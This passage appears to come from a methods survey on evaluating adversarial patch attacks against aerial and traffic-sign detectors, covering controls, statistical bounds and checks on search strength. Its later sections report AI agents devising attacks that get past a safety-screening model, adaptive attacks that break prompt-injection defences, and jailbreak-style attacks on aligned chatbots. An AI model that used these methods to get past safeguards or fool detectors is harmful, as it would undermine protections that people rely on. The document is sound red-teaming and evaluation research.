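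These controls did not cover the drone's camera or the distance, which seem to explain the failure. Even in a phone photograph of the whole Jeep, the patches on it caused no false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspected a problem of scale. They had optimised one patch at 160 pixels across, on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the digital patch was equivalent to one 48 metres wide. The print was 1.2 metres wide. From 400 feet, a typical drone lens with a horizontal field of view of 65 to 85 degrees would capture it at only about 10 to 15 pixels across in a video frame. In a digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. The researchers did optimise one patch for random changes of scale, but only between half and double its size.

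The videos cannot show whether a better pattern would have helped. Ten or fifteen pixels may be too few for any pattern to fool the detector, or these patterns may have failed because the researchers made them for a much larger image. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledged that they had not ruled out a successful physical attack. They still concluded that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems, but testing one Jeep on one property cannot support so broad a conclusion.

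Their digital results also show why the scoring has to match the attack. On images from a low-flying drone, the smaller patch cut one detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, but its average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. Average precision falls when the detector reports objects that aren't there, while average recall reflects how many real vehicles it finds, so the patch was creating false vehicles and hiding almost no real ones. Hartnett and colleagues looked for both effects in their videos, but an evaluator who counted only missed vehicles would have recorded a null result even though the attack worked.

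The detectors also performed poorly without an attack. The one used on the close-up photographs had an average precision of 0.05 on its own clean test images, while the winner of the competition that supplied those images scored 0.28. Another of the four detectors scored 0.00. When a detector already makes many errors, the errors an attack adds are harder to see.

### A size-matched control

Any sheet of paper stuck to a sign covers part of it. A size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same position, measures how much of an attack's apparent effect comes from the covering alone.

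D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small test car. They compared plain white and black squares with three patches optimised to look like natural images. The table gives the change in the detector's stop-sign confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the largest size.

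| Distance | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.323 to −0.359 |
| 0.38 m | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 to −0.307 |
| 0.45 m | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 to −0.147 |
| 0.60 m | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.041 to −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.004 to −0.013 |

At 0.30 metres, the white square had about three quarters of the effect of the best optimised patch. At 0.60 metres, the black square had a larger effect than all three optimised patches, and at 0.90 metres both squares did. D'Urso and colleagues gave no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise. But anyone who tested only the optimised patches would have credited the optimisation with an effect that came mostly from covering the sign.

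Sometimes, though, the control rules out the possibility that covering part of the person caused the missed detection. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector found a pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper, but missed the pedestrian completely when the sheet carried the adversarial pattern.

The decal team ran simulations with controls of the same size that used the decal's unoptimised design. The table gives the share of detectable vehicles that each detector failed to detect.

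| Detector | Optimised decal | Unoptimised control | Control as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |

The team summarised the controls as accounting for half to nine tenths of the raw detection success. This is true of three of the detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share is closer to a third. Either way, a raw success rate of 5% is weak evidence that the optimised pattern itself had an effect when an ordinary decal achieves 3% or 4%.

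Missing controls usually inflate positive results, but they can also produce a false null. On a simulated box truck, one segmentation model missed much of the truck's plain body, and any object on the roof improved its segmentation. The unoptimised decal raised the model's overlap with the truck's true outline by 0.153 on average, and the optimised decal raised it by 0.128. The attack therefore seems to have backfired when compared with the clean truck, but to have done some damage when compared with the unoptimised decal. A plain grey square raised the overlap by only 0.085, so against that control the attack again seems to have done no damage. Researchers should therefore choose the control before seeing the results, and an unoptimised version of the same design isolates the effect of optimisation better than a grey square does.

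The usual way to use a control is to subtract its success rate from the attack's. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that this understates the attack when the control itself does a lot of damage, because the attack gets no credit for images that the control also breaks. The alternative it proposes is to score the attack only on the set G of images in which the model still finds the person with a grey patch in place:

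conditional success rate = (images in G that the attack breaks) / (all images in G).

Suppose a grey patch hides a person in 40 of 100 images, and the adversarial patch hides the person in those 40 and 30 more. Subtraction gives 30%, while the conditional rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Both figures are valid, since subtraction measures how much the optimisation adds over the whole set, and the conditional rate measures how often it succeeds in images where the grey patch did not hide the person. If the grey patch hid the person in 95 images, however, the conditional rate would be based on only five images.

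The conditional rate also requires the same scene with each patch, which is hard to arrange outdoors. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) show how camera angles and shadows differ between supposedly matched photographs, and note that these differences can fool a model by themselves. They avoided this by rendering every attack in a driving simulator, in 7,200 combinations of object, weather, position and viewpoint, with clean and random-noise versions of the same scenes. The rendered scenes match perfectly, but this method leaves out the printer and the real camera. In a physical test, a fixed camera and frequent swaps between the patch, the control and the bare object can provide much of the same matching.

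### Controls in two aerial studies

The decal team cited two earlier studies as agreeing with its physical result. The desert test by Hartnett and colleagues does agree, but *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that printed patches worked. A patch on the roof lowered the detector's average score for a car to between 20% and 75% of its value without the patch.

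Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The scores and total numbers of video frames match, so the two papers describe one physical experiment. It offers limited support for the idea that attacks weaken when printed. Patches laid around a car cut the detector's scores by about 81% to 86% in the digital tests, but printed versions cut them by only 57% and 25% on the two cars tested. But in one of the two locations, printed roof patches did about as well as digital ones.

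Neither paper reports a printed control, so it is unclear how much of the physical effect came from covering a car's roof with a large sheet of paper. The digital controls suggest it could be a lot. On standard test images, Du and colleagues' random patterns had 27% to 58% of the effect of their best optimised patches. Woo and Lee's random roof patch cut average precision from 56% to 20%, and their optimised one cut it to 6%, so the random patch had 72% of the optimised patch's effect. Measured by the detector's scores, it had only 40%. Woo and Lee attribute the loss of performance mainly to the optimised patterns, which the scores support better than the precision does.

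### What zero successes can rule out

If an attack succeeds with probability r in each photograph, and the photographs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n photographs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of r at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

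| Independent failures, no successes | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.133 |
| 24 | 0.117 |
| 59 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.01 |

If an attack fails in all of n independent photographs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than about 20. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with an attack that works most of the time. To rule out a success rate above 5% at the same confidence level, researchers need 59 failures and no successes.

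The bound applies only to r(x₀), the rate for the object the researchers built, not to r*, the rate for the best possible object. Even ten thousand failures with the same decal would not be evidence against the explanation that the search missed a better one.

The same formula gives the power of a test, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. With n independent photographs and a true success rate of r, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A test with 21 photographs has a 93% chance of detecting an attack that works 12.1% of the time, but only a 67% chance if the attack works 5.1% of the time. Researchers should calculate the power before the session, using the smallest success rate they would care about.

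If the control also causes errors, one success is no longer enough, because researchers have to distinguish two error rates. Suppose the true rates are 5.1% for the decal and 3.4% for the control, as in the simulation with RetinaNet. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 2,200 independent photographs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and few physical tests use nearly that many.

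### Photographs from one pose

The formulas above assume independent photographs, but photographs taken from the same position share the angle, the distance, the placement of the patch and any glare on it. If the attack fails in one, it will probably fail in the next for the same reason.

A common approximation for the effective number of photographs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of photographs from each position and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0 every photograph counts in full, and with ρ = 1 each position counts once.

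Video makes the problem worse. D'Urso and colleagues ran their detector for 15 seconds in each configuration while the car and the sign stood still, which yields many frames but little more information than a single photograph. Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 frames with patches in one location, which is about three minutes of footage at 25 frames per second.

The right unit depends on the claim. Testing a claim about vehicles in general requires many vehicles, whereas one vehicle is enough for a claim about that vehicle under many conditions, provided it is tested under many independent conditions. In its simulations, the decal team held back three vehicles for testing and based its margins of error on differences between those vehicles rather than between the thousands of images. The margins were so wide that they could exclude zero only if the decal worked on all three. The team rightly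 described this as a limit of the test, not as evidence that the decal had no effect.

### The decal session by these standards

After 21 failures and no successes, the decal team reported an upper bound of 0.133 on the success rate. The simulated success rate for views from nearly straight above was 0.121, so the team concluded that the session had not ruled it out. Three more independent failures would have ruled it out, because they would have lowered the bound to 0.117.

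But the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses. If each pose counts once, the bound is about 0.35, and an attack with a success rate of 0.121 would produce no successes 40% of the time. The team varied the lighting across three conditions, so the pairs were not exact repeats, and the best figure lies between 0.35 and the bound for 21 independent pairs. If the correlation between pairs from the same pose were 0.5, the bound would be about 0.25. With only two model vehicles, the session supports almost no claim about vehicles in general.

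The simulated rate of 0.121 is also a questionable benchmark. The session used RetinaNet, which the optimised decal defeated in simulation at a rate of only 0.051 over all views. The decal's rate against each of the four detectors was no higher than 0.11 at any viewing angle. Its rate against the segmentation model that the team used to optimise it was 0.127 over all views and 0.289 within 10 degrees of vertical, so 0.121 doesn't match that model either, and it is unclear which model and control the figure belongs to. If the relevant rate is 0.051, then 21 independent photographs would show no success a third of the time, and seven would show none about 69% of the time.

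The photographs may also have been too easy for the detector. The simulated successes that the team illustrates were narrow. The detector's confidence started between 0.57 and 0.90, and the remaining scores after the attack were between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.50. In the physical session, RetinaNet's confidence in the clean vehicle was at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 photographs. In those photographs, a decal that lowered confidence by 0.3, a large effect, would still have counted as a failure.

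The team avoided this problem by looking at the change in confidence. Confidence fell by 0.024 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. But a single pose with a fall of 0.150 accounted for nearly all of the effect, and without it the average fall was 0.003. The team treated that pose as an anomaly and did not claim an effect. These measurements are better evidence of failure than the count of successes, because they show that the decal barely changed the detector's confidence in six of the seven poses.

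The decal had one success outside the 21 pairs. The three excluded pairs all showed one of the vehicles from the closest position, at an equivalent altitude below the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the clean vehicle in two of these pairs, and in one the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356. The team reported this success, explained that it had excluded the pair because of its altitude and not its outcome, and declined to estimate a rate from two photographs.

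That is a reasonable way to handle it, because the bound was meant for the simulated altitudes. The decision would be more convincing if the team had fixed the range before the session. The team also had to reconstruct the altitudes afterwards from the known length of each vehicle, because it had assembled its frame of distance markers incorrectly. If the bound covered all 23 pairs in which RetinaNet found the clean vehicle, one success would raise it from 0.133 to about 0.19, even if every pair were treated as independent.

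The excluded success is also the closest the session came to a positive control. It suggests that the printed decal could affect the detector from close enough, and that the scoring would register a lost vehicle. But it is only one photograph, of a vehicle that the detector had barely found without the decal. The team estimates that a session would need on the order of 100 usable pairs to detect a success rate of 0.121. Those pairs would have to come from many different poses, and the session should also photograph a patch already known to fool RetinaNet in print.

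## Whether the attack's search was strong enough

Even a well-controlled test covers only the patch the researchers built. They can assess the search that produced it by checking how the optimisation behaved and whether more effort improves the result.

### How much weak attacks have hidden

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap between measured and true robustness a name. Let L be a model's average loss if an attacker always found the worst permitted change to each image, and let L̂ be its average loss under the attack that researchers actually ran. The model's obscurity to that attack is

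L − L̂.

Accuracy measured under an attack can't be lower than accuracy under the strongest possible attack, so it is only an upper bound on true robustness. Uesato and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask whether the evaluation would have found harmful inputs if the model had any. This is close to asking for p, the probability that determines how much a null result should change our beliefs.

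Five defences for image classifiers were tested, all digitally. Where a defence made gradients unusable, the attack used SPSA, an optimiser that needs only the model's outputs. SPSA nudges every pixel up or down at random, compares the outputs for opposite nudges, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
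|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| A network that removes adversarial noise | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts images towards more typical ones | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | no reduction |

The noise-removing network had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks built without knowledge of it. For their "white-box" test, its designers optimised images against the undefended classifier and then tested them on the defended one. Uesato and colleagues treated the noise remover and the classifier as one network and ran a standard gradient attack on it.

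Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, held up against SPSA, which left its accuracy at 51% and broke only 0.2% of images that the gradient attack had not. Uesato and colleagues picked the other four defences because they expected to break them, so the table can't be used to estimate how often published robustness claims are false.

### Six checks on the search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six checks for gradient-based attacks.

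| Failure | What the check measures | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient of the loss at the input | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Substitute a simple derivative for the component at fault |
| Unstable predictions | Average relative change in the loss at 100 random points very near the input | A change of 10% or more | Average the loss over many random variations |
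| Successes found but not returned | Every step of the attack | An earlier step fooled the model but the final one does not | Keep the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | The fall in the best loss over the last 10 steps, as a share of its whole range | A fall of 1% or more | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| Surrogate mismatch | The result on the surrogate and on the target | The attack fools only the surrogate | Include every part of the target in the optimisation |
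| Failure without limits | An attack with no limit on the size of the change | The attack still fails | Change the loss function |

The first two checks use a small sample of images and come before the attack, because failing either would make a full run pointless. The next three come after the attack. The last is for an attack that keeps failing when the other checks haven't found a reason.

**Unavailable gradients.** *Keep It Real* (2025) states that making gradients hard to compute "does not equate to genuine robustness". For example, defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a classifier to be so certain of its answers that the computed gradient vanishes. Pintor and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack from 95% to 1% by using the scores the model computes just before converting them to probabilities.

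For a printed patch, a zero gradient usually comes from rounding each colour to the nearest available ink, since a small change in the requested colour usually leaves the ink unchanged. The standard fix is to round as normal but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is then no longer zero, but it may be a poor guide for the search. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* reports that the team that ran the toy-vehicle session had handled ink colours this way. In a trial on four fixed images, the loss stuck at 0.68 within 100 steps. When the optimiser instead chose directly among the inks for each region of the decal, the loss reached 0.43.

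One defence made a classifier's loss so jagged that individual gradients were meaningless. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random variations of the input, ran the attack for longer and fixed a bug in it. Together, these changes cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%.

EOT adds noise to patch optimisation because it draws new simulated views at every step. With only one or two views per step, the gradient may mostly reflect which views were drawn. Pintor and colleagues' check varies the input but not the views, so it can miss this. A simple substitute is to compute the gradient of the same patch twice, with different views, and see whether the two gradients point in similar directions. If they don't, each step needs more views.

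Recent evaluations still depend on these first two repairs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on the images that AI agents receive from shopping websites. Agents that first compressed the images kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the compression, and 8.3% against one who approximated its gradient. When agents added random noise instead, averaging over noise draws helped the attacker cut their accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%.

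Pintor and colleagues found that a standard attack in four widely used software libraries returned its last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Against the defence with the jagged loss, this hid a success for 23% of the images. Someone optimising a patch can avoid the problem by saving it at regular intervals, scoring each version on simulated views that the optimiser has not used, and printing the one that scores best.

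**Incomplete optimisation.** One defence, a group of networks trained to differ from each other, kept 48% accuracy when its designers attacked it for 10 steps, but 0% when the attack ran for 100. Patch losses fluctuate from view to view, so a test of whether more steps strengthen a patch attack should use a fixed set of views or average the loss over many steps.

In early tests, the decal team compared increasingly strict limits on how the decal could look. After 400 optimisation steps, the attack seemed to work best at a middle level of strictness. Since looser limits can't lower the best achievable success rate, this peak had to come from the search or from chance, and it disappeared when the team used 3,000 steps. Anyone who tests nested limits can check for a similar peak without running more experiments.

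**Surrogate mismatch.** Another JPEG defence was tested by its designers using attacks on the classifier without the compression. Including the compression in the attack cut accuracy from 74% to 1% or less. A patch optimised in simulation always relies on a surrogate too, because the printer and camera are simulated. If the patch works in simulation but fails in print, that is a sign of possible mismatch, but this result alone doesn't show whether the simulation was poor or no printer could preserve the pattern. Transfer attacks carry the same risk because they are optimised on a substitute model.

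The simplest known-solution test removes the limit on how much an attack may change an image. The attack could then turn the image into a picture of something else, so a solution must exist, and an attack that still fails has a faulty search. Pintor and colleagues ran two standard attacks on six newer defences with published robustness results. The test found failures for all six, on between 2 and 10 of the 10 images tried. They called the evaluations unreliable but did not repair them, so it is unknown whether the models are less robust than the evaluations suggested.

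The equivalent for a patch is to remove the limits on colour and size and require it to work from only one view. The decal team did this in simulation on 24 images, except that they kept the size fixed.

| Patch | Images in which the vehicle was lost |
|---|---|
| One printable decal for all vehicles and views | 10 of 24 |
| One patch in any colours for all vehicles and views | 14 of 24 |
| A separate printable decal for each image | 24 of 24 |
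| A separate patch in any colours for each image | 24 of 24 |

The team concluded that its decals are limited because each one has to work for every vehicle, altitude and position. The single-image results show that the loss function and gradients work. But finding one pattern for hundreds of images is a harder optimisation problem, and the optimiser may have stopped well short of the best shared decal. The failure of patches against driving planners in *Off the Rails* was ambiguous for the same reason.

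Pintor and colleagues applied the six checks to two evaluations they considered sound, and none triggered. One evaluation tested an undefended model, which had 0% accuracy under attack, and the other tested an adversarially trained model, which had 48%. They warn that a stronger attack could still succeed even when no check triggers. They compare the checks to software testing, which catches known kinds of bug but doesn't prove that a program has none.

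### A search failure that looked like robustness

The decal team nearly reported a barrier to the attack that didn't exist. To test whether a model's internal design affects how easily a decal can fool it, the team attacked two segmentation models with the same decoder but different backbones. ConvNeXt-T uses convolutions, which apply small filters across the image, while Swin-T uses attention, which weighs parts of the image against each other within local windows. The team had white-box access to both models and attacked them with the same settings.

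The attack on ConvNeXt-T worked in 12.5% of the simulated images where the model had found the vehicle. On Swin-T it worked in 0.5%, barely more than the 0.3% for an unoptimised decal. The decal team notes that, at face value, the Swin-T result would suggest that windowed attention makes a model immune.

Over 3,000 steps, the loss fell by 12% for ConvNeXt-T but rose by 8% for Swin-T, so the optimiser was making the decal less effective against Swin-T.

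The likely cause is the loss function, which used the model's probability p that each pixel belongs to a vehicle. Its gradient contains the factor

p(1 − p),

which is tiny when the model is almost certain. For a typical vehicle pixel outside the decal, the factor was about 0.01 on SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model that the team had used for its main decals. On Swin-T it was about 0.0003.

The team switched to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more certain. It also began choosing directly among inks, as described above. Both losses fell after these changes.

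| Model | Attack | Success rate | Unoptimised decal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Original | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Repaired | 0.162 | 0.010 | 0.152 |
| Swin-T | Original | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Swin-T | Repaired | 0.059 | 0.003 | 0.056 |

A success rate of 5.9% is still low, and the result would still be null under a 50% threshold. But the apparent immunity was an artefact of the search. Swin-T still looks harder to attack than ConvNeXt-T. The net effect on Swin-T was a little over a third of that on ConvNeXt-T, though this comparison rests on one run per model. The team has already repaired the search once and can't rule out that another repair would narrow the gap. It made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

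Pintor and colleagues' checks might have missed this problem. Their check for incomplete optimisation tracks the best loss so far. If the loss only rises, that value stays flat, which looks like convergence. Their gradient check triggers on a gradient of zero, but most pixels here had very small, nonzero gradients. Plotting the raw loss was enough to reveal the problem.

The white-box score of 0.5% on Swin-T was also suspicious, because the team's main decals, which it had optimised against other models, worked on Swin-T in nearly 4% of cases. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, applies a similar rule. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags an evaluation if an attack without gradients beats the attacks that use them.

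The same repair did not noticeably improve the attack on SegFormer-B0. In a shorter comparison on that model, the original loss scored 0.147, the log-odds 0.136, and the log-odds with direct ink choice 0.139, differences small enough to be noise. The flaw that disabled the attack on another model was harmless here, so an attack that works on one model still needs to be checked on the next.

### Effort curves

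An effort curve plots an attack's success rate against the effort spent, so it shows whether success was still rising when the search ended. A single success rate doesn't show this. Uesato and colleagues published the data for such a curve when they compared three gradient-free attacks on an undefended classifier that was right 75% of the time without an attack. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as each attack averages more gradient estimates per step.

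| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A researcher who used only ZOO and stopped at 512 estimates would have seen accuracy drop from 75% to 69% and might have called the classifier robust. With sixteen times as much computation, ZOO reduced accuracy to 10%. Either of the other methods would have exposed the weakness at the original budget.

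If the success curve is still rising when the search budget runs out, the search has probably not found the best patch. This is evidence against a barrier but doesn't rule one out, because the curve could still level off below the threshold τ. A flat curve is harder to interpret, since it may only show that this search method can't improve the patch further. Testing this requires a different method.

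A small change to an attack can greatly alter its results. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of one automated attack that differ only in their loss function. Against defensive distillation, the first version left accuracy at 99% and the second left it at 0%. Against a defence that tries to detect attacked images, the first left accuracy at 3% and the second left it at 68%. For one of these models, a flat accuracy curve from either version alone would therefore not have been evidence of robustness.

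For a printed patch, four kinds of effort are worth plotting:

- **Steps.** More steps show whether a single run has converged.
- **Restarts.** New random starting points show how much depends on luck. Three runs of the decal attack on SegFormer-B0 scored between 0.127 and 0.172.
- **Design variants.** These include other loss functions, colours, shapes and simulated views. The decal team tried three random palettes with the same number of inks and similar lightness and saturation, and they scored 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. That spread is about three times the variation between restarts, so more restarts with a poor palette would have been a waste of computing time.
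- **Physical reprints.** Printing the same design again shows whether one bad print caused the failure. Printing several designs matters more, because the best patch in simulation may not be the best on paper.

A curve of the best result so far can never fall, and noisy measurements will make it rise by chance. Suppose ten printed patches have no effect, the detector misses the object in 5% of photographs anyway, and researchers take 20 independent photographs of each patch. There is a 54% chance that at least one patch will show a miss rate of 15% or more. Researchers should therefore photograph the best-scoring patch again and report only the miss rate from the new photographs.

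The attacker's limits, such as patch size, must also stay fixed along the effort curve. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a search that enlarges the patch whenever progress stalls. This is a sensible way to find a working attack, but any later improvement may come from the larger patch rather than the extra searching. Each patch size therefore needs its own line on the curve.

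### Attacks designed by AI agents

Published evaluations often stop after one or two design variants, partly because trying many used to take months of expert work. AI agents (language models that can write and run code and act on the results) now do some of this work.

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and a fixed computing budget per attack. Each agent repeatedly proposed a new attack algorithm, implemented it, ran it and studied the result. One target was a model that screens messages for safety. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best published attack got past the screen 48% of the time, and the best attacks from two independent agent runs did so 75% and 80% of the time. A second target was trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. The best earlier method succeeded against it in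 82% of cases, and a method that an agent had developed on unrelated models succeeded in all of them.

The effort curve in *Claudini* also shows how misleading a plateau can be. For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to adjust the settings of 25 published attacks, with 100 trials for each, but progress stalled. The agent had beaten the best tuned attack by its 6th experiment, and by its 82nd it had reached a loss ten times lower. Anyone relying on the tuned attacks could reasonably have concluded that the search was finished.

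Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning known methods. When an agent started with only one published attack and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Both losses were measured on the single request or set of targets being optimised, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. On the safety-screening model, the published attacks had lower losses than the agents' attacks on the request used for development but higher losses on new requests. Patch researchers can be misled in the same way if they plot the loss on the views used for optimisation.

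*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, success rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. A barrier claim calls for the same assumption, since the best feasible patch is equally effective however long it takes to find.

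Both studies concern language models, so part of the lesson may not apply to vision. Nasr and colleagues note that people still outperform automated attacks on language models, whereas simple gradient methods have long beaten any human at attacking image models. Agents may therefore have less room to improve on a good gradient attack in vision. But the Swin-T failure came from a poor choice of loss function, which is the kind of choice an agent could easily vary.

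The closest test in vision, *AutoAdvExBench*, uses digital attacks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for published image-classifier defences and asked them to break each one. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but 37% of those in their original research code. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack does not prove that a defence is broken, because they may have run a simplified or badly tuned version of it. The results date from mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

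Work from 2026 has moved towards agents that manage image attacks. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used language models to choose, tune and blend three known attacks on deepfake detectors, which try to tell generated images from real ones. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this to five attacks and reported higher success than *ARMOR* and a standard automated attack on target models that the agents could not query. The agents can also relax the limits on the image changes, within bounds, so a fair comparison must use the same limits for each system, as Korgialas and colleagues say they did.

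Neither system involves a printer or a camera, and there appears to be no published equivalent for physical patches as of December 2026. Printing and photographing every candidate would make an agent much slower. It would be more practical for the agent to search in simulation and print only its few best designs, but the result would still depend on the simulated printer and camera.

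## Trying the attack on problems known to have a solution

The most direct way to test a search is to run it on a problem known to have a solution. Removing all limits on the attacker guarantees a solution, but makes the problem much easier than the one the attacker faced. Zimmermann and colleagues developed a harder test for digital attacks, which keeps the limits and ensures that a solution exists within them.

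### The binarization test

The test is designed for classifiers whose last layer is linear, which includes most standard networks. The layers before it form the feature extractor f*, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, or readout, turns the features into a label. In nearly all the evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, the attacker could change each pixel by up to ε = 8/255 of its range. For each test image x, the steps are:

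1. Sample 999 random images inside the permitted region around x, and one at a corner of the region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
2. Pass all of these images and x itself through f*, which stays exactly as it was.
3. Train a new linear readout g that gives x and the inner images the label 0 and the corner image the label 1. If no readout separates them perfectly, skip this x.
4. Combine the two parts into a new classifier, h(z) = g(f*(z)). Since h labels x as 0 and the corner image as 1, the corner image is an adversarial example within the attacker's limits.
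5. Run the original attack on h, starting from x. It succeeds if it finds any permitted image that h labels 1, whether or not this is the planted one.
6. Try about as many random permitted images as the attack tried, and record whether h labels any of them 1.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 images per defence and set the pass mark at success on 95% of them.

Keeping f* matters because it usually contains a defence's obstacles to gradient attacks, such as a jagged loss. The researchers also rescaled the new readout so that its scores covered the same range as the original's, because a test model with less extreme scores would hide problems like the tiny gradients in the decal team's first attack on Swin-T.

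The random search in step 6 shows how hard the test is. Evaluators can make the test harder by adding inner images or by moving the dividing line between the two labels closer to the planted image. For one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks, which had reduced the original model's accuracy to 32%, 8% and 0.7%. As they moved the line closer, the two weaker attacks solved fewer of the test problems, but the strongest still solved all of them.

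They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. This often produces a high score, so the score is informative mainly when compared with that of random search. A score of 98% is very weak evidence of an attack's strength if random search scores 90%.

### Results for thirteen defences

The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

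One of these two defences had a reported accuracy of 60% under attack, but the attack solved only 4% of the test problems because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the bug was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack solved all the test problems and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

The other defence tries to detect and reject attacked images, so an attack has to fool the classifier without being rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test. In the first, the planted image escapes rejection. In the second, they reversed the detector's decisions, so the attack had to find an image the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack, also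 designed to avoid rejection, scored 99% and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the researchers had set the attack to move away from the label the classifier predicted rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not expose this error because h always labels x correctly, which makes the two labels the same. For the defence in the other evaluation, random search solved more than 75% of the test problems, even with 9,999 inner images, so passing was only weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

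All thirteen defences eventually broke, so the eleven out of thirteen figure measures how often the test catches a weak evaluation, not how common weak evaluations are.

### Brute-force test cases for language models

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to interpret a null result for language models. The paper tested two leading attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the input. ARCA produced toxic output in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

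Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions using GPT-2, an older model small enough to search by brute force. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", it is probably a closing bracket. They picked outputs that occurred about once in a million, then tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced the same output.

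ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could choose ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force solved every case, but it is not a fair benchmark because the researchers built the cases from what brute force had found. Random search is a better benchmark. If one sequence in a million works, a million random tries will find at least one that works about 63% of the time.

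Because of these failures, the null result for Vicuna was almost no evidence of robustness, but the failures did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that an improved attack "may be able to induce harmful output" in a model trained to avoid it. Their main reason was that image attacks worked every time on the models they tested that accept both images and text.

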